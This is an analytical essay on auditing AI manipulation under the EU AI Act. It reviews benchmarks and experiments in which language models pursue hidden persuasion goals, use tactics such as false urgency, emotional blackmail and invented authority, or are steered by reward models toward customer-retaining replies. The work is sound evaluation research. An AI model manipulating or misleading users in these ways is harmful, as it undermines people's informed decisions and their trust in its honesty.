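*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment close to that third comparison. People talked to an AI agent that was trying to shift their beliefs, and an interface pointed out the agent's manipulative tactics to some of them during the conversation. Beliefs moved towards the agent's goal by an average of 15.3 points out of 100 without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. This suggests that being aware of manipulative tactics can remove much of their effect. But warnings may also make people distrust sound arguments, so a stricter test would include a group that saw similar warnings attached to harmless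 sentences.

Authorities normally consider how a technique is likely to affect an average member of the targeted group, an approach borrowed from consumer law. The guidelines set no percentage at which influence becomes unlawful, and because the average consumer test is not statistical, nobody has to prove that a certain share of people changed their decision. A 26-point difference between two replies would be useful evidence, but it would not settle the case. Showing that every sentence was true would not be a complete defence, because EU courts have held that accurate information can mislead through its presentation. The guidelines also say that people need to know the available options to make an informed decision, so the missing cheaper plan would be relevant.

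Article 5 also excludes manipulative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, though these may still break consumer law, which has no harm threshold. The guidelines consider the harm's severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and how vulnerable the affected people are. An unwanted subscription that the user can cancel next month would probably not qualify, but a ruinous loan might, even if the replies that steered people into them had the same 26-point effect. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the conditions together set a high bar and include some highly subjective elements.

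A company can break the rule even if nobody planned the manipulation. The guidelines cover systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or because those techniques earn rewards, but they exempt incidental behaviour if the provider took appropriate precautions. A large effect is not enough to prove a violation, because an authority must also identify a prohibited technique.

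### Judging tactics without alternatives

Many evaluations look only for manipulative techniques and do not compare a reply with others. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists 15 manipulation strategies, including false urgency, emotional blackmail, invented authority and encouraging dependence. It tested 13 language models on 1,000 scenarios. In each, the model exchanged four rounds of messages with GPT-4o, which played a user with a particular personality and weaknesses. A version of GPT-4o then rated each strategy from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged above 30.

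With this approach, a score of zero means the judge found no sign of the strategy, whatever other replies were possible. A company can't improve its result by training its assistant to give equally manipulative replies every time. The judge also read the reasoning each model wrote before replying, which may reveal an aim that the reply conceals.

The total score still has no threshold at which manipulation begins. A score of 30 out of 150 doesn't mark one, and a total of 10 could come from one flagrant threat or several mild compliments. The link between tactics and effects is also uncertain. Yue and colleagues found a correlation of −0.89 between the total score and the user's resistance to influence, but the user was a language model. A judge can also overlook effective wording that matches no item on the list. The actual subscription reply invents nothing and makes no threat, so it might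 score close to zero.

Misrepresentation is easier to define, because a judge can compare what a reply says or implies with the facts. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) calls these facts the reference basis. A model misrepresents something if it makes a significant claim that conflicts with the reference basis or goes beyond what it supports. Six of the paper's ten criteria cover things a model should not do, such as fabricating evidence, and four cover things it should do when the situation requires, such as admitting uncertainty. A conversation passes only if it meets every criterion that applies.

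With GPT-5.5 as both the model under test and the judge, 82% of 120 conversations passed. Fogliato and colleagues then changed one choice at a time. Telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence raised the pass rate above 90%. Replacing the language model that played the user also raised it above 90%. Changing the judge could even reverse the order of the models under test:

| Judge | Pass rate of GPT-5.5 | Pass rate of Opus 4.7 | Pass rate of Grok 4.3 |
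|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first when it is the judge and last when Grok is. Two judges can also pass similar shares of conversations but disagree about which ones should pass. The GPT-5.5 and Opus judges passed 82% and 80% of GPT-5.5's 120 conversations, but they disagreed about 26 of them and both flagged only ten. Opus more often objected to small concessions under pressure from the user, while GPT-5.5 more often objected to literal errors of fact.

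An auditor who judges a reply directly doesn't have to choose a set of alternatives, but still has to choose the criteria, the judge and how much evidence to require. These choices may be easier to inspect. For example, a company can dispute a written rule about fabricated evidence more easily than an estimate of how an idealised reader would respond.

### Measuring tactics and effects in the same study

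Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative cues and measured effects on people in the same nine experiments, all using Gemini 3 Pro. In each experiment, about a third of participants talked to a version of the model that had a hidden goal and was told to use particular manipulative cues. Another third talked to a version that also had a hidden goal but was not told to use the cues and was told not to deceive or invent information. The rest read the information cards.

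Participants rated their opinions from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers recorded whether those who started on the side the model or cards favoured became more convinced, and whether those who started on the other side switched. They also gave participants a chance to act. In the policy experiments, people could sign a petition or donate part of a bonus worth about $3 to an organisation that shared their final view. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake real bonus money on their choice. In the health experiments, they could give up some of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The petitions, funds and supplements were fictional, and the researchers told participants so afterwards.

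A language model checked the policy conversations for eight cues taken from *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies from the version instructed to use them and in 8.8% of replies from the other version.

The version told to use the cues used them more than three times as often as the version without that instruction, but the two did not differ significantly in their effect on any of the four policy outcomes. Both did better than the cards on three of those outcomes. In finance, the version told to use the cues strengthened existing beliefs in more people, but the two versions were about equal in switching beliefs and getting people to stake money. In health, the version told to use the cues switched more beliefs than either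 the other version or the cards. The version without the instruction strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

The health result shows how much the control matters. The cards were as one-sided as the model, and in the health experiments they took the form of focus group reviews, which participants may have found convincing. A model that does no better than one-sided cards could still be much more persuasive than balanced information or no information.

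Individual cues also had mixed results. Conversations in which the model appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the participant moving towards its goal, while those in which it maligned other people or cast doubt on the participant's surroundings were more likely to. These correlations don't show that the cues caused the outcomes. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so some may be due to chance.

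Comparing the two versions of the model also tests alternatives, but between sets of instructions rather than single replies. It would isolate the cues better if the instructions had not also differed on deception. Akbulut and colleagues call the effects they measured "persuasive efficacy" because a good argument may have changed a participant's mind in a conversation that also contained a manipulative one.

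Researchers could combine direct judgement with paraphrasing to test a particular cue. A judge would first flag the replies that contain, say, a false promise or an appeal to guilt. A model would then rewrite each one without the cue, keeping the true facts, and new readers would see one version or the other at random. Comparing the two groups' responses would show whether the cue made a difference.

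### When a comparison supports a verdict

Some manipulation may be visible only by comparison. The doctor's "90% survive" contains none of the eight cues, so a judge who reads only that sentence has nothing to flag. Comparing it with other wordings can show that the choice of wording mattered. Comparison is also fair to the speaker, because it doesn't blame them for errors that readers would have made after any reply.

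The opposing argument is that manipulation is something a speaker does to a particular person, and messages nobody sent cannot change what happened. A lie is wrong even if every other reply on the list was a worse lie. A comparative verdict can also change long after the conversation. If someone writes a clear reply next year with a gap score of zero, the excess of the original subscription reply rises from 0.26 to 0.32, although its sender could not have known about the new reply.

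Auditors can answer the objection about lies by judging lies separately, alongside the comparison. To answer the objection about later discoveries, they need to limit the comparison to replies that the speaker knew about or could reasonably have found. That limit is sensible, but it is usually hard to show what a company or its assistant could have found.

Best-of-k selection makes the auditor's case easier to prove. Suppose the assistant drafted the third reply along with 19 others, and the company's software sent the 62% reply because a reward model predicted that it would keep more customers. The company's own records would then contain the milder reply and the reason for rejecting it, so the company could hardly argue that this reply was unavailable. The auditor would still have to test both replies on real readers and justify a limit on the acceptable difference.
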